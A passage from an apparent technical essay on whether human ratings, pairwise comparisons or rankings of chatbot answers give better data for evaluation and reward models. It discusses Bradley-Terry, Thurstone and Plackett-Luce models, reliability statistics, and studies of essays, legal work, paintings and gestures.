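The fitted scores predict that A beats B 75% of the time, A beats C 85% and B beats C 65%. The rates in the table are 70%, 90% and 60%, so each prediction is five points off, which chance could easily explain with ten comparisons. Thurstone's Case V, fitted by averaging the gaps, predicts 76%, 87% and 66%, so the choice between the two models hardly matters with data like these.

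The scores have no natural zero, because adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore rank three dangerous answers correctly without showing that all three are dangerous, which a rating can show.

### What the models assume

Both models place every answer on one hidden scale. Suppose A beats B because it is safer, B beats C because it is more complete, and C beats A because it is shorter, each by 7 to 3. Every answer then has ten wins and ten losses, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. It misses the 7-to-3 preferences because a single scale cannot represent a cycle. Thurstone gave a related warning that pooling many people's choices is safe only if the group is not split into camps with prejudices for or against particular features.

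The models also treat errors as independent. If ten annotators copy one another, they supply only one independent judgment, but the model counts it as ten. Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions count similar judgments, whether or not they are correct, so a shared bias enters the scores as if it were quality.

Finally, according to Han and colleagues, unique finite scores exist only if, however you split the answers into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, its best-fitting strength would be infinite, because every increase would make the results more probable. Thurstone's model fails in the same situation, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

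The usual fix is to add a little imaginary data. Newman assumes, before seeing any results, that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which has the same effect as giving each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item. The 2014 paper instead changes the win table by a small amount, and warns that different amounts can produce different rankings. Reward models depend less on direct comparisons between answers, since they compute scores from the text and can compare two answers that no annotator did.

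### Seven tasks, scored or compared

Whether to collect comparisons depends on how noisy they are. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk with 100 workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give every item a number or to pick the higher item in each pair. They then converted the numbers into choices between consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error.

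*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) later revised many of the error rates, and the 2016 journal version kept the revised values. The table gives both sets because the changes affect the conclusion.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | 2014 figures (comparing, scoring) | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 6%, 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
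| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13%, 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 17%, 46% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 40%, 46% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 20%, 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 29%, 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 31% | 35% | 22%, 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

*Taglines and images have no correct answer, so their figures show how often workers disagreed. Times are medians for the whole task, from the revised version.*

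In the 2014 figures, comparing does better than scoring on every task, with the largest gap for distances. In the revised figures, that gap shrinks from 29 points to 3, and scoring is slightly ahead for taglines. With about 50 workers per format, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The clear advantages for comparing are on circles and piano notes, both perceptual tasks. Taglines are more like chatbot answers, and in both formats workers disagreed about them almost as often as if they had answered at random.

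The times also need careful interpretation. Both formats covered the same items, so if each item appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared items made half as many judgments as those who rated them. In that case, scoring a circle took about 7 seconds and comparing a pair of circles took about 8. For taglines, a comparison took about 1.5 times as long as a rating.

### Why ratings do not automatically contain more

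A comparison computed from two ratings cannot contain more information about the thing measured than the ratings do. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add such information. The comparison also loses information, because it records which rating was higher but not what the two ratings were. This argument does not cover comparisons that people make directly, so those can still be more informative than ratings.

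The theorem is correct, but it applies only if people compare two items by silently scoring each and choosing the one with the higher score. Comparisons would then contain the same errors as converted ratings. When people judged circles, converted ratings were wrong nearly three times as often as direct choices, so people must be comparing in some other way, such as looking for the difference directly. Rounding may explain part of the gap in some tasks, because a coarse scale produces ties.

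Let s_c be the standard deviation of the error in one rating, and s_o the standard deviation of the error in one comparison. If people compared two items by rating each one, the two rating errors would combine to make s_o equal to √2 × s_c, or about 1.41 s_c. Shah and colleagues conclude from the lower error rates that s_o is usually below this value. In the 2015 version, they made the stronger claim that s_o was below s_c.

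Lower noise per judgment does not settle the matter, since a comparison still yields only one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how accurately the best possible method can estimate the scores of d items from n judgments, given the least favourable true scores. Statisticians call this the minimax error. For large n, with judgments spread evenly, the average squared error per item is

ratings: d s_c² / n

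comparisons: between 0.0008 κ d s_o² / n and (5/κ²) d s_o² / n

Here κ = Φ(2B/s_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/s_o)), and B is the largest distance of any true score from the average. Both errors grow with the number of items and fall with the number of judgments in the same way. The better format therefore depends on the noise levels and the range of quality, and collecting more data does not change which format is better.

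The bounds are too loose to show where one format overtakes the other. Even at the largest possible κ, 1/4, the constants are 0.0002 and 80, a 400,000-fold difference. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

They also combined the judgments of five randomly chosen workers, repeated this 100 times, and compared the resulting scores with the truth. For piano notes, comparisons gave a lower squared error than ratings (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, the errors were nearly equal (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for ratings). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one.

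The result for distances deserves little weight, although it looks the most impressive, with a tau of 0.547 for comparisons and 0.085 for ratings. A tau of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order. That matches the 2014 error rate for scoring distances but is hard to reconcile with the revised rate of 20%, since combining five people's ratings should not normally make the order so much worse.

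### The two-answer case

For two answers of nearly equal quality, we can replace the loose bounds with exact constants. Suppose a team can collect n judgments to estimate the quality gap between answers A and B.

If it collects ratings, each answer gets n/2 of them. Each average has variance s_c² / (n/2) = 2 s_c² / n, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

ratings: 4 s_c² / n

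If it collects comparisons, it observes the proportion of wins for A, which has variance 1/(4n) when the answers are close. Near an even split, a small change in the gap changes this proportion by 1/(s_o √(2π)) times as much, where π is now the circle constant. Dividing the variance by the square of that slope gives

comparisons: (π/2) s_o² / n ≈ 1.57 s_o² / n

Comparisons beat ratings when 1.57 s_o² < 4 s_c², or equivalently when s_o < 1.60 s_c, where s_o is the noise in a comparison and s_c is the noise in a rating. Comparisons come out ahead even when people make them by scoring both items, which gives s_o = 1.41 s_c, because the calculation counts each comparison as one judgment although it involves two scores.

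That advantage disappears when the two methods are matched on the number of answers read. An annotator who makes n comparisons reads 2n answers. Making 2n ratings instead would reduce the variance to 2 s_c² / n, so comparisons beat ratings only if s_o is below 1.13 s_c.

| Cost of one comparison | Comparisons win if s_o is below |
|---|---|
| 1 rating | 1.60 s_c |
| 1.5 ratings | 1.30 s_c |
| 2 ratings (equal cost per item read) | 1.13 s_c |

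For example, suppose s_c = 1 and s_o = 1.2. A hundred comparisons estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.15. A hundred ratings give 0.20, but two hundred ratings, which require as much reading as a hundred comparisons, give 0.14. For the same budget, comparisons are therefore more precise if the team pays per judgment, and ratings are slightly more precise if it pays for reading time. Most of the time spent judging long chatbot answers goes to reading, so their cost is probably near the bottom row unless the annotator has to read both answers anyway.

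The better method seems to differ between the Mechanical Turk tasks. If all pairs of circles had been equally hard, error rates of 6% and 17% would put s_o at about 0.9 s_c, below every threshold in the table, so comparisons would be better. For taglines, error rates were about equal, which suggests an s_o near 1.41 s_c. Since a tagline comparison cost about as much as 1.5 ratings, ratings would be slightly better, though the data are too noisy to be sure.

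When different people rate the two answers, s_c must also include differences in how they use the scale. In the wellbeing survey by Benjamin and colleagues, random error was so much larger than personal shifts in scale use that including the shifts raises s_c by only 9% near the middle of the slider. On those figures, cancelling personal scales helps only modestly, so the case for comparisons depends mostly on people making smaller errors when they compare than when they rate.

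### Which pairs to compare

The figure of 1.57 holds only for close pairs. Comparisons measure large gaps less precisely than small ones, whereas ratings measure both equally precisely. If A beats B 99 times in 100, the gap could be large or enormous, and one more loss would change the estimate a lot. Thurstone warned that a proportion of 0.99 is less reliable than one of 0.55, and his weighting formula gives 0.99 about a ninth of the weight it gives 0.55.

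| Chance that the better answer wins | Comparisons needed, Thurstone | Comparisons needed, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 56 | 250 |

*Number needed to estimate the gap as precisely, in each model's own units, as one comparison of an evenly matched pair.*

At 99.9% the models differ more than fourfold, so estimates of very large gaps depend heavily on which curve the analyst assumed.

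Pairs of answers close in quality are the most informative about the size of the gap between them, but it takes many comparisons to find out which answer is better. To pick the better answer with 95% probability, a majority vote needs about 270 comparisons if that answer wins 55% of the time, but only three if it wins 90% of the time.

The choice of which pairs to compare also matters. Suppose annotators compare 20 answers of similar quality in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The estimated gap between the first and last answers is then the sum of 19 estimated gaps, including their errors. With n comparisons in total and c = 1.57 s_o², the variance of this estimate is 361 c/n. Comparing every answer with one central answer lowers it to 38 c/n, and spreading the comparisons over all 190 pairs lowers it to 19 c/n.

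Shah and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The total squared error grows with the square of the number of items when annotators compare all pairs, or compare every item with one central item. It grows at least with the cube when the pairs form a chain, or two large groups joined by a single pair. They then assigned 140 workers per task to five patterns of pairs, and the results broadly matched the theory, with all pairs doing best and the chain worst. Comparing all pairs is impractical for large collections, since 1,000 answers form 499,500 pairs. Comparing each answer with a few well-spread partners achieves the same rate of error growth with far fewer pairs.

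Pairing each answer with its nearest neighbour in quality gives close contests but connects the answers in a long chain. Comparing every answer with one very bad answer keeps the links short but makes the contests lopsided. A reasonable compromise is to compare every answer with one of middling quality, or with several spread across the quality range.

### When biased ratings slow a learner down

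The rating errors discussed so far have been random. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies ratings with a systematic distortion. A system must use a fixed batch of human judgments to choose the best answer to each kind of prompt. Its loss is how much worse its choices are than the best available ones.

The assumed distortion keeps answers in the right order on average but changes the gaps between them. In the main example, true quality lies between 0 and 1, and the average rating is its square. An answer worth 0.1 then gets an average rating of 0.01, and a worthless one gets 0. To tell them apart, the system has to detect a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which takes 100 times as many ratings at the same noise level. Near the top of the scale, the same distortion helps, because answers worth 0.9 and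 1 get average ratings of 0.81 and 1, which widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.19. The result therefore holds only if the bias compresses the gaps the system must detect.

In the worst case, the loss falls as 1/n^(1/4) with n of these ratings, but as 1/√n with n comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model without bias. Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons. If the batch also covers some answers thinly and the noise has heavy tails, a standard cautious method that marks down answers with few ratings may never reach the best choice, however much data it has. Knowing the exact noise distribution fixes this failure, but not the slowdown from the bias.

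Comparisons lose their advantage if they have the same bias as ratings. When Ji and colleagues assumed that people compare the distorted values instead of the true ones, they found that with two answers, the number of ratings needed is less than s_c²/4 times the number of comparisons. Ratings then need less data unless s_c exceeds 2, which is twice the length of the whole scale.

This result shows that comparisons do not inherently protect against bias. They help only if people's comparisons are less biased or less noisy than their ratings. The result does not show that ratings are generally better, because the model also assumes very noisy comparisons. With values limited to between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the best possible answer at most a 73% chance of beating the worst, whereas workers in Shah and colleagues' study picked the larger circle 94% of the time.

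Ji and colleagues infer that they are, since training on comparisons has worked well in practice. That evidence is indirect, because the success could have other causes. The circle and piano tasks directly support the inference about noise, but the tagline task does not. The theory also assumes that bias never changes which answer people consider best. Annotators who prefer a padded answer to a correct one violate that assumption whether they rate or compare answers.

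## When people both rate and compare, which judgments are more reliable?

Comparisons help only if people make smaller errors when they compare than when they rate, and researchers can test this only by collecting both kinds of judgment on the same material. Many of the experiments come from education, where examiners have tried comparing essays instead of marking them.

### Comparing essays instead of marking them

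In what educators call comparative judgement, several people look at pairs of essays and decide which essay in each pair is better. Software fits the Bradley-Terry model to their decisions to give each essay a score. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes a typical case. Candidates in a 2014 English exam for 16-year-olds wrote a diary entry or blog, averaging about 500 words, and examiners marked 150 of these essays out of 40. Two more groups of examiners later compared the same essays in pairs. One group saw random pairs, and the other saw pairs chosen by an algorithm based on earlier results.

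Researchers usually report the scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the variation between the fitted scores is real. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give the formula as

scale separation reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

where SD² is the variance of the scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each has a standard error of 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.64) / 4 = 0.84.

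The formula for scale separation reliability uses the model's own standard errors, whereas split-half reliability checks one group of people against another. Kinnear and colleagues computed both statistics for 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education but also from coffee tastings and images taken by spacecraft. The median scale separation reliability was 0.91, and the median split-half correlation was 0.79. The usual Spearman-Brown correction raises 0.79 to 0.88, which removes most of the gap. But the two can differ widely. In one dataset from nine novices, the scale separation reliability was 0.76 and the split-half correlation only 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues therefore advise researchers to aim for a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8, not the customary 0.7.

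Reliability depends heavily on the number of comparisons per essay. According to Kinnear and colleagues, Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 educational assessments in 2019 and concluded that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per essay and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison counts towards both of its essays, so 1,000 essays would need 5,000 to 7,000 comparisons for 0.70 and 13,000 to 18,500 for 0.90. These ranges are rough because they come from differences between assessments. Within a single set of essays, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that raising reliability from 0.70 to 0.90 takes almost four times as many comparisons.

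In comparative judgement, a reliability of 0.90 describes a score that pools dozens of judgments. If 12 comparisons per essay give a reliability of 0.70, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of one comparison at about 0.16. If a single examiner's mark has a reliability of 0.5, two or three marks per essay would reach 0.70. High reliability in comparative judgement is therefore not enough to show that comparing is more reliable than marking, because the essays may have been read more times.

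Extra judgments also help less when people have different preferences. In three of the datasets, members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza. Reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons, probably because tastes differ.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Some platforms avoid lopsided pairs by pairing essays adaptively, matching those whose current scores are close. An early study, *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

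Adaptive pairing may greatly inflate reliability figures like this one. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that it can produce values above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

Suppose the examiners toss a coin for every pair. After four rounds, about one essay in sixteen has won every time by luck, whether the pairing was random or adaptive. Under random pairing, its opponents were ordinary essays that won about half of their other comparisons. Under adaptive pairing, its later opponents were other lucky winners, so the model treats its wins as victories over strong essays and gives it a higher score. Unlucky essays get lower scores because they lose to one another. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays. The top and bottom essays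 rarely meet, so few comparisons can show that each would beat the other half the time.

Real data show the same pattern. Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 in 19 adaptive datasets and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive ones, all with fewer than 52 comparisons per item. The bias that inflates reliability may also change the order of the items, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024). Concern about the problem led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

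The usual reliability statistic is also not trustworthy when teams rank chatbots by pairing close competitors as results come in. A safer check is to have two groups of annotators judge the same items separately, each with its own sequence of pairs, and correlate the two sets of scores.

### Lawyers with rubrics and without

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as advising a client on the restrictions that apply before a merger closes or drafting questions for potential jurors.

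The researchers needed a correct order that did not come from either the ratings or the comparisons, so they had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, write each piece of work at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the level for six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The researchers deliberately made the differences subtle. When they asked GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, to pick the better output, it preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67.

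For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either scored all three against a rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The formats alternated from task to task. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, which awarded points for things the work should contain and deducted points for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

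| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Agreement of single judgments with the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 min | 4.73 min |

*For single judgments, two equal rubric scores count as half right.*

Comparisons did better than ratings on every measure. For single judgments, their advantage was 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The much larger gap in the first row comes from pooling.

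Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels, such as excellent and good. If each lawyer independently picks the better level with probability 0.669, a majority of 17 will be right 93% of the time. If the probability is 0.542, the majority will be right only 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. Pooled comparisons put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, while average rubric scores did so for 57%. Pooling therefore increased the advantage of comparisons from 13 percentage points to 34.

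The rank correlation widens the gap further because, with three levels and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels therefore lowers it from a perfect 1 to 0.5. The pooled figure is relevant to a benchmark that combines many people's judgments, while the second row is relevant to a team that will judge each pair once.

Pooling lawyers' ratings would not help if the rubric omitted what separates an excellent memo from a good one, because every lawyer using it would miss the same thing. The data cannot show whether that happened here, because with only 30 tasks, ordering 57% of pairs correctly is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

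Individual criteria rarely separated the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent outputs earned more points than good ones in 13.3% of cases and fewer in 11.1%. Removing deductions barely changed the order, so they were not the main problem. The rubrics were also largely on topic, since 80% of the 84 criteria in five of them matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A likely explanation is that a criterion that awards a point for mentioning an issue gives a lawyer's work no extra credit for handling it better.

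The experiment therefore tested these particular rubrics, not ratings in general. No lawyer gave an overall score, such as 5 out of 7, which could have reflected persuasive writing or good judgment that no criterion covered. When making comparisons, the lawyers saw two outputs instead of one and judged the work as a whole instead of point by point, and either difference could explain the result.

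Agreement with the intended order also varied with experience. Among lawyers with four to seven years in practice, 74.3% of comparisons and 55.5% of rubric judgments matched that order, compared with 55.7% and 50.6% among those with at least 20 years. The most senior lawyers may have had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt, or they may have paid less attention to surface features such as length.

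### How much of the advantage was length

The better outputs were also longer. Excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and always choosing the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers clearly did not follow that rule, since they scored only 66.9%, but length could still have influenced them.

To find out, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent output and had the model rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same number of words. The lawyers chose the excellent output in 70.3% of the original comparisons and 43.7% of the reversed ones.

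A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that does not, Q. It assumes that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. For outputs of equal length, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent one 57.0% of the time.

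Some of that 66% may not be bias. A longer memo may cover more exceptions and risks, so lengthening the weaker output may have improved it. But the lawyers' choices barely changed with the size of the gap in length, which we would not expect if every extra paragraph added value. In the original data, they chose the longer output 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was.

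The predicted 57.0% is only 2.8 points above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures come from different sets of outputs, and rubric scores may also have benefited from length, since most of their criteria reward completeness. The repeat test covered only comparisons, so it doesn't show how much of their lead over rubric scores would remain if all outputs were equally long.

### Paintings, captions and gestures

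Studies of images and video have tested plain ratings more fairly. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) cites a 2015 perceptual study by Phelps and colleagues on the quality of medical images. Pairwise comparisons and ratings that involved ranking the images both gave more accurate assessments than ordinary ratings did. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from considering images together, whatever form the answer takes.

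The most detailed data on art come from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three categories: flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. They rated each of the 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of those paintings, with ties allowed.

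| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each expert's ranking with the panel's | 0.714 to 0.870 | 0.777 to 0.923 |
| Average score an expert gave | 2.30 to 3.65 | – |
| Share of extreme scores (1 or 5) | 10% to 81% | – |
| Share of ties | – | 0% to 25.7% |
| Agreement on the same pairs, kappa | 0.306 | 0.373 |

*Ranges run from the lowest expert to the highest. For kappa, the researchers converted ratings into choices and counted equal ratings as ties.*

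The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though each had studied example paintings for every score level. One gave a 1 or a 5 in a tenth of their ratings, while another did so in four fifths. Part of the spread in average scores may reflect real differences between the paintings, since each panel rated a different category. Comparing paintings removed the differences in scale use, but the experts then differed in how often they declared ties, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

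The correlations in the first row overstate how much more reliable a single comparison is than a single rating, because each expert's comparison ranking drew on about 24 comparisons per painting and the rating ranking on one score. The kappas are a fairer test because both describe choices between the same pairs. Comparisons have only a small advantage on kappa, though it appeared in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect. Some of that advantage may come from ties on the coarse rating scale, or from the experts always making the comparisons second, when they already knew the paintings.

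Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, tested eight people on captions for photographs. Each person rated ten captions from 1 to 5 and made ten comparisons between captions of different images and ten between two captions of the same image. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, dropping ties. Two people agreed on 85% of the choices derived from ratings, 95% of the direct comparisons between captions of different images, and 90% of those between captions of the same image.

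Differences in difficulty explain part of this. In an earlier set of ratings, captions of different images were 2.57 points apart on average, which made most of the choices easy. All the disagreement in that task came from one participant, who gave two unusual answers. Captions of the same image are the better test because they were only 1.16 points apart. The published scores give an average gap of about 1.4 points between the ten captions that people rated. People agreed more often when comparing captions of one image, even though those captions should have been slightly harder to tell apart. With ten questions, however, a few different answers could erase the five-point advantage in agreement.

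The gesture study is larger. Wolfert and Kucherenko showed 100 online participants videos of a talking avatar whose gestures came from machine-learning models. Every participant both rated and compared the videos on how human-like the movements were. The order of the two tasks varied between participants, which avoids the problem in the painting study. The average of 12 people's judgments had a reliability of 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about 25 people's ratings to match 12 people's comparisons. This is only a rough guide because the 0.62 describes scores and the 0.77 describes choices. A single person's judgments were unreliable in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.14 for ratings and 0.23 for comparisons.

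The higher reliability did not change any conclusion. Both formats showed a clear difference between the full gesture model and a version without access to the text, and a smaller difference between the full model and a version without access to the sound. Participants did not clearly prefer either format. Overall, 56% preferred comparing, which is within the range expected by chance if opinion were evenly split. People who had rated first preferred comparing, but those who had compared first showed no reliable preference.

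### Is comparing faster?

In all four studies, people took less time to compare two items than to rate both.

| Material | One rating | One comparison | Comparison as a multiple of a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work (rubric scores), Yang and colleagues | 4.73 min | 1.92 min | 0.4 |
| Captions, Minni and colleagues | 10.2 s | 9.5 s | 0.9 |
| Paintings, Zhao and colleagues | about 34 s | about 42 s | 1.3 |
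| Gestures, Wolfert and Kucherenko | 15.5 s | 25 s | 1.6 |

*Legal times are medians. Painting times are total hours divided by the number of paintings or pairs that the experts viewed, with five aspects judged each time. The gesture rating is half of the 31 seconds that people spent on a page with two videos.*

Comparing captions instead of rating them saved only a little time, and not reliably. Three of the eight participants were slower at comparing captions of different images than at rating, and four were slower at comparing captions of the same image. Minni and colleagues think comparing saves more time when the decision is harder, and they cite another study in which people took 27 seconds to rate a work of art and 10 seconds to compare two. In Zhao and colleagues' data, however, a comparison of paintings took longer than a rating. Their participants were specialists judging five aspects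 at once, which may explain the difference.

In the gesture study, comparing saved six seconds per pair, which may be partly because the software let participants play both videos at the same time when comparing but not when rating. Wolfert and Kucherenko consider the difference too small to matter unless each person makes about a hundred judgments or more. They also cite a 2018 study by Clark and colleagues in which people judged physical strength from pictures of male bodies. The two formats gave closely correlated scores, and comparing was 67% faster.

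The lawyers saved the most time, but they were comparing whole documents instead of checking a list of up to 26 criteria. They also saw each output in two of their three comparisons, so they had less to read the second time. Their comparisons matched the intended order 64.9% of the time in the faster half of the data and 70.8% in the slower half. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' suggestion that the lawyers saved some of the time by taking shortcuts, such as favouring longer outputs.

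Total time also depends on the number of judgments, and a project needs many more comparisons than ratings. Zhao and colleagues logged about 108 hours of comparing and 7 hours of rating for the same paintings. Their experts made about 122 comparisons per painting for each aspect, far more than the 26 to 37 that Verhavert and colleagues recommend for a reliability of 0.90. Following that recommendation would have cut the comparing to between 23 and 33 hours, still three to five times as long as the rating.

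For many purposes, adding raters would have been the better use of that time. Three experts spent about 1.4 hours in total on ratings, and their combined ranking correlated 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. One expert spent about 7 hours on comparisons, and the resulting ranking correlated 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The three experts have an advantage because they make up more of the panel, but the one expert's comparisons took about five times as long.

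### Where comparison wins, and what it improves

Comparison has its clearest advantage over rating for things that people see or hear directly, such as the size of circles or the pitch of notes. For paintings and gestures, it raises the kappa of a single judgment by 0.07 to 0.09, a modest gain, though for gestures it has about the same effect as doubling the number of annotators. Comparison also seems to help with captions, but there is too little evidence to estimate how much. For short persuasive text such as taglines, Shah and colleagues found no advantage. For long professional documents, comparisons beat one set of detailed rubrics by 13 points per judgment, but that experiment did not include plain ratings.

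The gains for paintings and gestures are in reliability, since neither has a correct answer to check against. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing validity by having experts discuss and agree on high, medium and low groups of paintings. When one painting was taken from each group, rankings from comparisons matched the experts' order 92% of the time, and rankings from ratings matched it 86% of the time. But the groups were also based on expert opinion, so the result shows consistency between two kinds of judgment more than accuracy.

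The legal result is the reverse, but it concerns validity, because Yang and colleagues measured success against an order they had built into the outputs. The lawyers' comparisons were not very reliable. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, and two people who each independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time. Agreement was low partly because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues warn against judging the reliability of the comparisons against that of the rubric scores, which was 0.442 where two or more lawyers had scored the same output.

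How much validity the lawyers gained by comparing memos depends on whether longer memos served clients better. If they did, the lawyers noticed quality when comparing that the rubrics missed. If not, about two thirds of their apparent skill at comparing was a preference for long documents.

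## Do rankings of several items give more than pairs?

An annotator who compares two long answers reads both and makes one choice. Ranking several answers to the same question yields more comparisons per answer read. A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. Collecting those 36 pairs separately would take 72 readings instead of nine.

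But some of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers follow from the others. An annotator who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the third pair adds no information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent two-way choices could carry.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the answers still available. For three answers,

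P(A first, B second, C third) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + π_C) × π_B / (π_B + π_C)

With the strengths fitted earlier to the three ibuprofen answers (2.57, 0.85 and 0.46), this gives 0.66 × 0.65 = 0.43. With only two answers, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

The same probabilities arise if the annotator forms one noisy impression of each answer and sorts the answers by those impressions, provided the noise has a particular distribution. Every pair that includes answer B then depends on the same impression of B. If an annotator misses B's false sentence and ranks it first of nine instead of last, that one mistake produces eight wrong pairs. Treating the pairs as independent also implies a 15% chance that the ibuprofen answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

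For answers of about equal quality, we can work out what a ranking is worth under this model. It is as informative as

2 × (K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs.

| Answers ranked | Implied pairs | Worth in independent comparisons | Worth if split into pairs | Information per answer read, relative to separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.6 times |
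| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.9 times |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 2.7 times |

*The last column assumes that people judge as accurately in a long ranking as in a pair.*

A ranking of nine items therefore gives about as much information as a third of the pairs it implies, but that is still much more than separate pairs give for the same amount of reading.

The fourth column applies when a team splits each ranking into its implied pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the scores approach the true values either way, but that fitting whole rankings is more precise once there is enough data. In the table, splitting loses 6% of the information for four answers and about an eighth for nine. The larger danger is that software may count the 36 pairs from a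 ranking of nine answers as independent, which makes the margins of error too narrow by a factor of 1.8.

In practice, it seems to matter little whether rankings are fitted whole or split into pairs. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained simulated robot arms on rankings of three to five images, and fitting whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce model worked about as well as splitting them into pairs. An AI model produced the rankings, so the experiment did not test people's ability to rank. The paper also cites Lee, Yi and Oh, who showed that longer rankings can in theory make learning more efficient if the items are well chosen, but who got better results in practice by splitting the rankings.

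### How InstructGPT's reward model overfitted

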